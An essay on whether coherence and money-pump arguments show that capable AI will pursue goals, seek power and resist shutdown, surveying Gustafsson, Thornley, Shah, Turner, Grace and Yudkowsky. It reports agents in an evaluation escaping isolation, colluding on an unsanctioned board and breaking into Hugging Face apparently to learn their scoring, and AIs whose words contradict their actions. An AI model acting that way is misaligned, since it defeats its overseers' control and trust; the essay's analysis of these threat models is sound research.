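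Neither Sen nor Broome thinks that a bare list of choices can violate a norm. Broome concludes that reason must forbid certain preferences, while Sen asks only for some standard outside the choices, and the guest's own aims can provide that standard. Nothing in the example requires her to care about manners, but her choices make sense only if she cares about more than fruit. Dreier needed this kind of fact about Maurice. We still have to explain how we could know what the guest cares about, since some aim can always be found to fit whatever she does.

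### Limits on interpretation

The philosopher David Lewis faced this problem in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986). He thought that we work out what people believe and desire partly by finding beliefs and desires that fit their behavior. But fit is not enough, because we can scramble any set that fits into a perverse one that fits equally well. For example, Howard may be refusing the injection because he wants a saucer of mud more than anything else and believes that people who refuse injections receive one.

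Lewis's solution was to add further rules of interpretation. We should presume that people believe roughly what someone with their evidence would believe, and that they want things it would make sense for them to want. We should also prefer contents that pick out natural divisions in the world to contrived ones, so Wittgenstein's pupil probably meant to add two each time, not to add two up to 1,000 and four thereafter. Evidence can overturn these presumptions. For example, if Howard has built a shelf for his saucers and keeps asking the nurse when the mud will arrive, he may really want the mud.

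An interpreter could also decide which outcomes differ without judging which desires make sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one response to the worry that the axioms are empty is to look for the best balance of fit and simplicity across all of a person's preferences. If Maurice minds being a coward, that explains why he goes to the mountains and suggests he will also accept dares and hide his fear of dogs. The table of ones and zeros fits his three choices just as well, but it needs a new pair of numbers for every new choice and predicts none of them. An interpreter who values simplicity will therefore split "home" into separate outcomes for Maurice. She will make a similar split for Herb only if his odd feelings about Volkswagen show up elsewhere in his life.

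Lewis does not rely on Broome's norms, even though his interpreter has to know which desires are reasonable. The interpreter uses that knowledge to work out which desires a person has, whereas Broome's norms restrict which desires it is rational to have. Suppose that all the evidence is in, and Herb really does care, for its own sake, what else was available when he bought his shares. Lewis's rules then give us no further grounds to criticize him. Under Broome's rules, Herb is still irrational, because the difference he cares about makes nothing better or worse.

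Broome's solution therefore needs limits on ends, while Dreier's needs only a fact about whether Maurice cares and a way to discover it other than simply reading it off his choices. The same holds for Sen's guest, as long as the standard outside her choices is her own aim and not a rule of etiquette that binds her whether or not she accepts it. Mamou's missing theory could in principle limit either ends or interpretation, but a limit on interpretation would suit him better because he wants a description that captures what the agent cares about. When Filipović keeps the outcomes coarse, he restricts what preferences can be about and relies on neither kind of limit, though he may need to know people's aims to judge how well their rules perform.

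A moderate Humean can thus escape Broome's dilemma if she believes that people's desires are real and that their choices are only part of the evidence for them. But according to the encyclopedia, many economists have traditionally been skeptical of any talk of desires beyond what a person's preferences establish, and they take those preferences to be all that behavior directly reveals. If choices are the only evidence we may use, we cannot tell whether Maurice minds being a coward, and the dilemma remains. Such an economist can still accept that the axioms are empty and use them to organize a description of what people want and believe, but she cannot then tell Maurice, or anyone else, that his preferences are inconsistent.

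## Does losing money in a cycle of trades prove a mistake?

An economist who goes only by Maurice's choices cannot tell him that his preferences are inconsistent, but perhaps she can show that he will lose money by acting on them. The machine that paid three cents to get its own apple back seems worse off, even if we don't judge its preferences among fruits. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an explanatory web page, repeats a similar example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone who prefers being in San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxis.

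If losing money in a cycle of trades always revealed a mistake, such losses could give pure instrumentalism the standard of error that Korsgaard thought it lacked. We could tell that an agent had made a mistake without saying which ends it ought to have.

### When is a payment a loss?

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2021) imagines a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. He is back where he started with less money, so the airline could claim to have money-pumped him. But he isn't worried, because he wanted to spend some time in Paris and then come home. Grace notes that people do this all the time.

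Omohundro's taxi passenger might make the same three journeys as a tourist who wants to see all three cities. Only the passenger is wasting money, but we can't tell that from the journeys and fares alone.

Paying to go around in a circle is a loss only if the agent cares about what it gives up and what it has at the end is the same, for that agent, as what it had at the start. The traveler cares about money, but being at home after seeing Paris is not the same to him as never having left. Gustafsson notes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that freely losing money is not irrational if you don't prefer having more of it. The trader could also take some of the agent's time or comfort, as long as the agent would rather keep it.

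Repeating the cycle doesn't prove that the machine is making a mistake. The trader could lead the machine through the cycle 33 times, leaving it with an apple and one cent. Most travelers would stop flying to Paris long before they went bankrupt, so we might suspect that something was wrong with the machine. But some children will spend all their pocket money on a carousel, even though it lets them off where they got on. Repetition is evidence about what an agent wants, and a strong enough desire to go around the cycle would explain any number of repetitions.

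### Scoring the fruit trades twice

The machine again makes its original three swaps, at a cent each. Suppose first that only its final holdings count, with each cent worth 1, an apple worth 5, and any other fruit worth nothing. Then suppose that the machine also cares about its history, and gets 5 for each kind of fruit it has held during the day.

| Swaps accepted | Final holdings | Value if only final holdings count | Value if fruit held earlier also counts |
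|---|---|---|---|
| None | Apple, 100 cents | 105 | 110 |
| One | Cherry, 99 cents | 99 | 109 |
| Two | Banana, 98 cents | 98 | 113 |
| Three | Apple, 97 cents | 102 | 117 |

If only final holdings count, completing the cycle is worth 3 less than refusing every offer. Changing the value of an apple doesn't affect this difference, because it changes both totals by the same amount. Making cherries or bananas more valuable doesn't affect it either, since the machine finishes with neither. As long as the machine values cents, the cycle is a sure loss, and no utility function over final holdings makes completing it the best choice.

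If the fruit it held earlier also counts, the full cycle is the best of the four options. The machine has paid three cents to hold each fruit in turn, much as the traveler paid for a trip to Paris. It would refuse a second cycle, which would cost three more cents without adding a new fruit. If every swap were worth 5 to it instead, it would keep trading until it ran out of money, and that would also be its best choice.

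The machine makes the same trades in both cases, so we can't tell from the trades which column to use. We chose a column when we first described the machine as preferring cherries to apples regardless of what it has held before. The charge that it wasted three cents depends on that assumption.

### What do Gustafsson's pumps assume?

*Money-Pump Arguments* defines an outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, so the traveler's outcomes would include having been to Paris. Gustafsson also requires the agent to know in advance which offers it will receive, because losing to someone who knows more than you doesn't necessarily show that you are irrational.

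A machine with this knowledge would escape the simple cycle. It would see that swapping its cherry for a banana would eventually leave it with an apple and fewer cents, which it likes less than the cherry. So it would take the cherry and stop trading.

In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump, the trader gets around this by asking for the money first. The trader offers to go away for one cent. If the machine refuses, the trader will offer to swap its apple for a banana at no charge, and if it refuses that, for a cherry, also at no charge. The machine reasons backward. At the last offer it would take the cherry, since it prefers cherries to apples. At the offer before that, it would therefore be choosing between a banana and a cherry, and it would take the banana. So its present choice is between an apple with 99 cents and a banana with a dollar. It prefers the apple by more than a cent, so it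 pays, though it could have kept both the apple and the whole dollar by refusing every offer.

To conclude from this that cyclic preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs several principles:

- An agent that prefers one thing to another would give up at least a little of something it cares about to get it.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
- What it is rational to choose now depends only on what you can still get, and not on what you have already passed up.
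- If certain preferences would force you to act irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational even if you never meet such a trader.

One could still defend the machine's trades by splitting outcomes. The machine might generally prefer an apple with 99 cents to a banana, but prefer the banana when it could have kept the dollar. Gustafsson accepts that unlimited splitting would excuse any series of choices, so he adopts a rule, much like Broome's, that two outcomes count as the same exactly when reason requires you to be indifferent between them.

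He then has to show that reason requires indifference in the cases that matter. He argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about whether you have been money-pumped. If the machine would later swap the apple away, it will not keep both the apple and the dollar, so it should treat that combination as already lost. He admits that this is a "substantial restriction on what can be rationally preferred" and a departure from purely formal decision theory.

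Someone who puts no limits on ends therefore can't use this pump to show that an agent has made a mistake. The traveler can presumably care rationally about having seen Paris, so being home after the trip is a different outcome for him from being home before it. Before we can say whether the machine lost anything, we have to decide whether it can rationally care about having held three kinds of fruit.

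A moderate Humean could argue more narrowly that if the machine in fact doesn't care how it got its apple, then paying to keep it was a mistake by the machine's own standards. This argument needs no rule about what the machine may care about. But it applies only to agents that happen to be indifferent in this way, and Gustafsson wants to show that cyclic preferences are irrational for everyone.

### Can an agent with cyclic preferences refuse to pay?

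The machine might resolve to turn down every offer and keep its resolution. Gustafsson objects that it would then have to refuse the cherry at the last step while still preferring it, and that it is irrational to choose against a preference that already covers everything you care about. If the resolution changes the machine's preferences so that it no longer wants the cherry, the machine avoids losing money only by giving up its cyclic preferences, which would suggest that something was wrong with them.

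Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, describes an alternative in which an agent could judge a whole series of choices by where it leads, using a rule based only on its preferences. Option A covers option B if the agent prefers A to B and to every option it likes less than B. The rule forbids choices that foreseeably leave the agent with an option covered by another available one.

An apple with a dollar covers an apple with 99 cents because the machine prefers it and because it also beats the banana, the only fruit that the apple with 99 cents beats. No option covers the apple, banana or cherry with the full dollar. So the machine may refuse to pay and then take the banana, even though it would rather have an apple and 99 cents. Thoma points out that this is no stranger than choosing from all three fruits at once, when the machine has to take one even though it prefers another.

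Gustafsson and Thoma disagree about whether each choice must make sense on its own, given the options the agent still has. If a rational agent can choose against a preference as part of a better series of choices, cyclic preferences need not lead to a loss. The trader's success would then show that the machine followed its preferences one at a time, not that it should have had different ones.

Thoma doubts, however, that preferences are the final standard. People usually form a preference between two options by weighing their features, and they can get this wrong. Someone might even come to prefer less money to more, other things being equal. Thoma says it would still be irrational for her to let a trader pump her, provided the payment really is a loss. On this view, a pump can reveal a mistake, but only if we know what the agent cares about beneath its preferences between options.

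### What if only the final state counts?

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) needs no trader. An agent moves from state to state over a fixed number of steps. It always sees which state it is in, and its action determines the next one. Only the state at the end has any value. If V(S, t) is the best final value that the agent can still reach from state S at time t, then

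V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1),

where S′ ranges over the states it can reach in one step. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a state with the highest V available.

A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* illustrates the idea with a building that has a front door and a side door. The agent can go to prize room A or prize room B from either door. Its policy is to go to A from the front door and to B from the side door. As with the two walks along the corridor, this policy is optimal only if the two rooms are equally good.

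Such conflicts can form chains. If one conflict requires final states A and B to have the same value, and another requires B and C to have the same value, then A and C must have the same value too. Wentworth and Lorell prove that when the chains link every final state, the policy is optimal only if all final states have the same value. Otherwise, the policy is optimal for some set of values that are not all the same.

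Their simplest example is an agent that could move to any state but always stays where it is. For instance, a machine might be able to swap any fruit for any other for free, but always keep the one it has. It keeps an apple when it could have a banana, and vice versa. The same goes for every other pair, so all the fruits must be equally good.

Once we fix what utility can depend on, some policies maximize no utility function except a constant one. But no trader could get any money out of the machine that never swaps. If it values all fruits equally, or cannot compare them, keeping what it has is sensible. The theorem shows that the machine isn't steering toward any particular fruit, but it doesn't show that the machine has made a mistake.

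Wentworth and Lorell say their argument depends on there being no reward before the end. If earlier steps could earn rewards, we could choose rewards that make any policy optimal, as in Shah's recipe. They answer the claim that everything maximizes utility by saying that coherence is about maximizing utility over something specific, and that it becomes demanding when an agent acts now to influence a state far in the future.

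Even the restriction to final states can fail to rule anything out. In the commenter's example, suppose that each room's state includes a record of the door the agent used. "Room A from the front" and "room A from the side" are then different states, so the policy contains no conflict. More generally, if no two routes ever lead to the same state, we can explain any route by saying that the agent wanted to end up where it did. Someone in the discussion concedes that this is technically correct, but points out that real agents can't observe the entire state of the world. The theorem doesn't cover such agents, though, because Wentworth and Lorell say that their proof fails when the current state is uncertain.

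Richard Ngo raised a related worry five years earlier in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He concluded that Shah was broadly correct, but thought the issue was more complex than Shah had suggested. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions he had used, but stood by the post's general argument.

His title describes a real difficulty. In a formal model, someone has listed the states, so we can check whether the agent faced the same choice twice. Outside the model, nothing recurs exactly. When the trader offers a banana for the second time, the banana is riper and the machine has made one more trade. We have to decide which of these differences to ignore before we can say the machine chose inconsistently.

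### Can an agent avoid losses without obeying the axioms?

Suppose only final holdings count. Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent could still violate the axioms of expected utility theory without suffering a sure loss.

The theorems usually cited do not rule this out. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, like Savage's, concerns which preferences a utility function can represent and is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replies that one could equally say there are no voting impossibility theorems, because those rest on assumptions too. This is a fair complaint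 about the title, but we still need a reason to expect capable agents to satisfy the assumptions.

Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose a woman has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. But she may still have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar. In that case she has a preferential gap, which completeness forbids.

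A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering her two swaps. She starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg. She has no preference against either swap, but she ends up a dollar poorer. Unlike the machine with cyclic preferences, she has no preference for either swap, so nothing forces her to make both.

Thornley suggests she can protect herself with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she will not accept the egg alone, so she keeps the album.

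This policy never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own responses. Suppose she turns down A and then has to choose between B and C, and the policy rules out B because B is worse than A. Choosing C would go against her preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. She would have foreseen that both options were worse than A, and would not have turned A down.

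Gustafsson has a more elaborate money pump for agents with preferential gaps. The owner of the egg pays a dollar at the start because she might otherwise end up paying two. Under Thornley's policy she doesn't face that risk, since after refusing to pay one dollar she will not pay two. Gustafsson's objection to such policies is that an option you have turned down is no longer available, and so gives you no reason to choose one way or the other now.

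That may be true, but Thornley does not need to show that reason requires the policy. According to the coherence argument, capable agents will have complete preferences because they will avoid sure losses. If they can avoid those losses just by remembering what they have turned down, it does not follow that their preferences will be complete.

The policy makes the woman's choices depend on her history even if she cares only about what she ends up with. She will refuse to swap the album for the egg if she gave up the egg and a dollar to get the album, but she might agree if she had inherited it. So an observer can't conclude that an agent has preferences about its history just because its choices depend on that history.

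A participant in the discussion of *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* thinks that using memory to protect an agent from exploitation leaves open whether we should model it as having a preference ordering over outcomes. This seems right, and it counts against using exploitation as the test. A machine with cyclic preferences could remember its trades and refuse any that would complete a cycle. It would lose nothing, even though it had the same preferences among the fruits as the machine that lost three cents.

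If Gustafsson's argument for completeness fails, so do his arguments for full transitivity, continuity, and the version of independence that expected utility theory needs, because they rely on completeness. Even with completeness, his argument for continuity is not quite a money pump, because the exploiter has to accept a tiny chance of giving something up. His argument against cycles of strict preference does not need completeness, so Thornley's objection does not affect it.

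### Do the axioms guarantee that an agent avoids dominated options?

Savage's theory derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences, and lets the agent bet on any set of circumstances. According to an April 2026 post, *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, this freedom has an awkward consequence when there are infinitely many circumstances.

In a lottery with tickets numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, Savage's axioms give each ticket zero probability of winning, even though one of them is certain to win. Suppose an agent can choose between a fixed prize and a prize whose utility is higher by 1/n if ticket n wins. The second prize is better whichever ticket wins. But the first hundred tickets have a combined probability of zero, and any later ticket adds less than 1/100, so the gain in expected utility is less than 1/100. The same reasoning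 works for any finite number of tickets, so the gain is smaller than any positive number and must be zero. An agent that maximizes expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two prizes.

The post extends the result to larger infinities using an extra axiom of set theory, and *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) describes the same failure. The failure is not a money pump, and whether a trader could exploit the indifference depends on further assumptions. It can't arise when there are only finitely many possible prizes. The post's author accepts that it also doesn't arise in the standard treatment of probability, which limits the events an agent can bet on and requires probabilities to add up even over infinite lists of events. The failure is therefore a weak reason to expect trouble from real machines, but it shows that an agent can obey Savage's axioms and still not prefer an option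 that is better in every circumstance.

### Is it worth becoming consistent?

The machine with cyclic preferences loses money only if someone makes it the right offers in the right order. If finding and removing the cycle would cost more than traders are likely to take, keeping it is better by the machine's own standards. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 argument by the philosopher Adam Bales that behaving as an expected utility maximizer can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits.

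Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, an agent cannot feasibly compute choices that both comply with the axioms and come close to maximizing its original utility function. It has to either approximate the maximum and violate the axioms, or comply with them and give up the approximation.

Gustafsson argues that cyclic preferences are irrational, not that it is useful to be rid of them, so the drawbacks of removing them don't trouble him. He also doesn't think completeness is too demanding for limited minds. An agent needs only a procedure for comparing options when the need arises, just as a calculator doesn't store the answer to every sum. But a short procedure can take impossibly long to run, so completeness may still be out of reach even if it requires little memory.

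Even an AI that became perfectly coherent without giving anything up might be hard to predict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree with Shah that we can infer little from coherence alone about the goals an advanced system would pursue. They say stronger conclusions typically require further assumptions, such as limits on which utility functions the system could have.

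## What must be assumed about an AI's preferences to predict its behavior?

The fear is that an AI too capable for anyone to exploit will pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown, not just have consistent preferences. *There are no coherence theorems* reconstructs the usual argument for this prediction roughly as follows.

1. Unless an agent behaves as if it maximizes expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies, like the machine that paid three cents to get its own apple back.
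2. A sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So a sufficiently advanced AI will behave as if it maximizes expected utility.
4. Such an AI will probably pursue goals, seek power and resources, and fight attempts to shut it down.

Thornley rejects the first step because an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses. Shah accepts the first three steps for the sake of argument but disputes the fourth. Every policy maximizes some utility function, so the third step rules out no behavior and gives us no more reason to expect an AI to seek power than to twitch.

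In a later comment on the post, Shah suggests imagining a world without chance, in which an AI can foresee the exact result of each action. An AI in that world would seem just as dangerous as one in ours, so the argument should work there too. But without chance, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires little more than transitivity, which rules out circular preferences. It is hard to see how that requirement could imply a threat to humanity.

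Shah also points out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that the classic case for resource-seeking AI assumes goals from the start. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* defines an AI as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. It then argues that such a system will turn its goals into a utility function and protect that function from change. The coherence argument, by contrast, has to get from utility maximization to goals.

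People also worry that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function could cause a catastrophe. Shah replies that this depends on the kind of function. Suppose a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to all others, and someone mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, but nothing terrible follows. The worry makes sense for functions that are wrong about something important, such as what makes human lives go well, and an AI that maximized one of those would already have a goal.

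Looking back on the post a year later, Shah said that it limits which arguments for AI risk are valid, and that those arguments rest on intuitions rather than provable theorems. This is not meant to show that AI is safe. Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems, meaning systems that reliably act to bring about certain results across many circumstances, but this is a prediction about people that can't be derived from the axioms. He also expects that an AI with an explicit utility function would usually be goal-directed, because such a function would have to be fairly simple, whereas a function fitted to behavior can be as complicated as the behavior itself.

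### Caring about outcomes

In 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher most closely associated with the coherence argument, commented that Shah's post had missed the argument's point. Someone replied by dividing the argument into two claims. The first is that outcomes are what matter to the AI, for some reason that still has to be given. The second is that a highly competent AI will seek resources and power if outcomes are what matter to it.

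"Outcome" here means a result, such as how much money is in the till. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the word is broader, and an outcome can be a whole history. In the extreme case, an AI has outcome-only preferences, which depend only on the resulting world states and not on the actions or path that led to them.

The reply makes both claims because a desire need not be about outcomes. An AI might want to avoid all planning and act at random from moment to moment. It would have no use for power, however competently it satisfied that desire. The person who wrote the reply still very strongly expects powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees this, so people could try to build a different kind of AI.

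Another commenter proposed counting only utility functions of the state of the world, where the state contains no log of the agent's actions. Shah's recipe doesn't work under that restriction. Shah asked in reply why we should expect an AI's preferences to be about world states. He thinks there are reasons, for example that people will want AIs that get things done. But anyone who has such a reason can use it to argue directly that AIs will be goal-directed.

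A commenter on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* would drop the technical vocabulary and ask whether an AI cares about what will happen in the future, instead of whether it acts "somewhat like" an expected utility maximizer. The question of whether it acts exactly like one would become whether it cares only about what will happen in the distant future. This makes caring about outcomes a matter of degree. An AI trained to be honest and helpful may also want to remain so next year, which is a preference about the future.

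### What would an AI that cares about outcomes do?

Nick Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis also contains two claims, as Thorstad observes in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The first is that certain means would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The second, which he infers from the first, is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those means. This inference does not hold automatically. Money would help most people with most of their projects, but many do not try to get rich, because that would take time they would rather spend on the projects.

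Alex Turner tried to formalize the thesis mathematically, notably in *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments* (2021). Suppose a machine stands at a junction. On the left is an empty closet that it can never leave, and on the right is a workshop where it can make cups, plates or bowls. We pick a utility for each of the four possible final states at random, independently and from the same range. Each state then has a 1 in 4 chance of being the best, so there is a 3 in 4 chance that the machine should go right. If the workshop could make 99 products, the chance would be 99 in 100, and we could confidently predict the machine's first move without knowing anything about what it wants.

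Turner's theorems cover much more complicated environments. If an agent cares about the far future as much as the near future, its optimal policies tend to lead toward places from which it can reach more final states. Turner treats acquiring resources as a special case of keeping such options open. For some rewards the best policy is to twitch or do nothing, but the theorems show that this is not true of most rewards.

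The prediction changes if utility ranges over histories instead of final states. Suppose the closet has three dead buttons, and the machine can press one of them. Pressing a button leaves no trace, so the final state is the same whichever it presses. If we assign random utilities to final states, the machine still has a 3 in 4 chance of preferring the workshop. But there are now six histories, three for each room, so if we assign random utilities to histories, the chance falls to 1 in 2. With nine dead buttons there would be twelve histories, and the machine would have a 3 in 4 chance of preferring the closet.

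Something similar happens if the state of the world records everything the agent has done. One discussion of Turner's work describes an agent that writes a string of text at every step. If each state contains all the strings so far, no two routes lead to the same state, and every choice leaves equally many possibilities open, so the agent has no reason to prefer one part of its environment for the options it offers. Turner's results therefore cannot show that an AI cares about outcomes. We can use them to predict its behavior only if we assume that its preferences ignore details such as which dead button it pressed.

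They also assume that the agent's utilities are random and its policy is optimal. Turner now thinks this makes the work a poor guide to real systems. In a note added to the post in May 2023, he calls it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment." Developers use rewards to adjust a neural network during training, but the resulting network need not want the reward, and its behavior is not the best possible way to get it.

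Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares derive a similar conclusion without random utilities. If an agent could use extra resources to get strictly more utility, and it does not care what happens in the region where those resources are, its best strategy is to take them, regardless of who lives there. The twitching robot is not a counterexample, because it already has maximum utility, so more resources would not give it more. An AI that cared even slightly about the people living in the region would not meet the conditions either, but it might still take the resources if it cared more about something else.

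Gallow's conclusions are more modest than Turner's. Gallow finds three biases when an agent's desires are random: toward preserving those desires, toward choices that allow more choices later (as with the workshop), and toward leaving less to chance. To illustrate the third, suppose an agent can have A for certain, B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and we draw all four utilities uniformly from between 0 and 1. The value of the toss is the average of two random numbers, which tends to be middling, so the toss is the best option only about 29% of the time, against about 35% each for A and B.

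These preferences are slight compared with a drive to take over the world. Gallow finds no bias toward any of the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligent machines would probably cause an existential catastrophe. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further and suspects that nobody can define instrumental convergence well enough to make meaningful predictions about the real world. That seems too harsh on Turner and Gallow, who make definite claims about agents with random utilities. But developers do not pick an AI's preferences at random, so we need to know what sort of preferences training will produce.

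### Does training make an AI care about outcomes?

Yudkowsky's comment gives the most direct reason to expect AIs to care about outcomes. Developers train many AIs by reinforcement learning. If the rewards depend on later results, Yudkowsky says, training will remove strategies that go in circles, because they do badly. Evolution has done much the same to animals, which in daily life mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. Training would also remove a love of trading in circles for its own sake, so an imaginary AI with that love is no objection.

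For example, if the fruit trader's developers score only what it holds at the end of the day, it scores lower by completing the cycle than by refusing every offer, so the habit should fade over many rounds of training.

But if the developers also gave enough points for each kind of fruit the machine had held during the day, training would teach it to trade in a circle. The preference for results comes from what the developers score. Yudkowsky allows for this by speaking of environments that grade later outcomes. Developers have strong reasons to use such environments, since checking a result is often easier than judging how someone reached it. They already train models on tasks where a program can verify the answer, for example by running code the model wrote.

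Yudkowsky also cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

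According to Yudkowsky, the attack succeeded because the agents had not developed strong preferences about arbitrary details of their own histories. He says such preferences would have made them too incoherent to break out. The incident is good evidence that current AIs can work toward a distant result through many steps that have no value in themselves. The hypothesis that the agents wanted to know how their scoring worked explains why they looked for that information and might help us guess where they would look next. A utility function that assigns a 1 to exactly the history that occurred would also fit their behavior, but it would have given nobody a reason to expect a break-in.

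It is much weaker evidence that the agents cared only about results, or that they consistently maximized anything. Yudkowsky's own interpretation suggests that an AI can be dangerous without being consistent as a whole. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* (2026), he argues that the part of a current AI that talks to users does not seem to control the part that writes code or prose. He compares the talking part to Friedrich-Werner von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who passed on friendly reassurances that he probably believed and learned of the German invasion only hours before it began. If AIs are like this, a model may sincerely tell a user that it would never attack another company's computers while its agents are attacking them. Its words and actions would not fit any single set of preferences, but it would still be effective.

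### Can pressure toward consistency create goals?

Grace agrees with Shah that any behavior could be coherent, but denies that coherence is therefore useless for predicting behavior. A consideration can make some kinds of behavior less likely without making any impossible. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on the beliefs and preferences it actually has, so an observer's ability to invent preferences that fit its behavior does not show that the agent is coherent.

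In one of Grace's examples, an assistant bot signs you up for a gym at $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 and cannot go to the morning classes. If the bot just likes agreeing to things, it has made no mistake. But suppose it wants you to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these desires differently each time it compares them. Then it is wasting money it would rather you kept. If it can notice this and change, it has a reason to, and it will probably behave differently next time.

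Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. The first is enjoying a quiet chat. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are still, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

An inconsistent AI might reform itself, its developers might reform it because its mistakes lose them money, or more consistent AIs might outcompete it. An example from the two-claim analysis bears on competition. A class of high-school students plays a stock market game for pretend money. They don't care how much they end up with, but they love making the prices show numbers such as 69 and 666. Anyone who did want money would find easy profits everywhere, so the market would look badly incoherent. Another commenter replies that the pranksters would soon run out of money, leaving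 the market to players who trade more consistently. This is right if anyone in the class wants to win, but otherwise nobody will exploit the pranksters, and the silly prices can last until the class ends.

Grace also thinks that reform will usually make an agent more goal-directed. Suppose a robot sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen. It is more likely to settle on about twelve than to develop an unrelated desire or to want the exact sequence of trades it has already made. Few processes of this kind would produce a robot that twitches for the sake of twitching. The reformed robot will also get more of what it wants, because it no longer undoes its own work. Similarly, a company that cycles through three CEOs with different plans makes less progress on any of those plans than it would under a single CEO.

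Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is, but notes that it evidently hasn't been strong enough to make humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure also doesn't apply to some odd preferences. A robot that always trades fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays, and ten on other days, is consistent and has no reason to change. Its owner might have a reason to change it if she doesn't care what day it is and notices that the robot is giving up too many blue balls on Tuesdays.

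A commenter on Grace's post objects that the argument depends on preferences inside the agent, which are explained only in terms of behavior. Grace suggests in a footnote that a preference may be something that tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. The commenter says that if we have to find those tendencies by looking at behavior, we face Shah's problem again. We may be able to look inside an AI instead, so the objection isn't decisive. But the definition in the footnote also includes outcomes, so an agent that has preferences in this sense is already a little goal-directed.

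Grace's argument therefore explains how an AI's weak goals might become strong, but not how an AI without goals might acquire them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) includes this condition when it concludes that there will be some pressure for advanced AI to become more coherent, and arguably more goal-directed, "given some minimal initial level of goal-directedness." A commenter on Grace's post suggested that Shah could prevent misunderstandings by changing his title to "Coherence arguments require that the system care about something."

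One reviewer of Shah's post thinks Yudkowsky always meant coherence arguments to show that if an AI has goals, expected utility maximization is the right mathematical model for it, not that an AI will have goals. This reading makes the argument more plausible but less useful for prediction. The reviewer admits that knowing that goal-directed agents maximize expected utility "doesn't buy us much" without further constraints on the utility function.

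The reviewer gives a separate reason to expect AIs to have goals. Protecting the world from dangerous AIs may require people to make very sophisticated long-term plans, and the ability to make such plans is almost by definition goal-directed. Shah disagrees, pointing out that Google Maps plans routes but does not try to gather resources or prevent anyone from switching it off. An AI could likewise find good plans and leave people to carry them out.

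The reviewer answers that Google Maps works only within a model its designers gave it, whereas a generally intelligent AI would build its own model of the world and discover how useful resources are. It also might not matter much who carries out the plan, since people who follow a plan they cannot understand are only acting as the AI's hands. That is a good reason to be careful with the plans, but it doesn't show that the planner wants anything. A planner could know that more computers would help it find better routes and still not try to get any, if nothing in it turns that knowledge into action.

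### Can an AI care about its actions instead?

Even if training on results tends to produce AIs that care about results, developers may be able to give them other preferences as well. A critic of the coherence argument, writing in May 2026, gives the example of two AIs that trade stocks. The first is an ordinary trading agent that cares only about profit, and the second is defined by what the first would do.

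- When the profit-seeker's next trade would be legal, the second agent gets 1 for copying it and 0 for anything else.
- When the trade would be illegal, the second agent gets 1 for making no trade and 0 for anything else.

This is Shah's recipe, except that the numbers describe behavior somebody wants instead of behavior that has already occurred. Like the first agent, the second maximizes a utility function, and it will make nearly as much money as long as profitable trades are usually legal. It does not break the law even when doing so would be very profitable.

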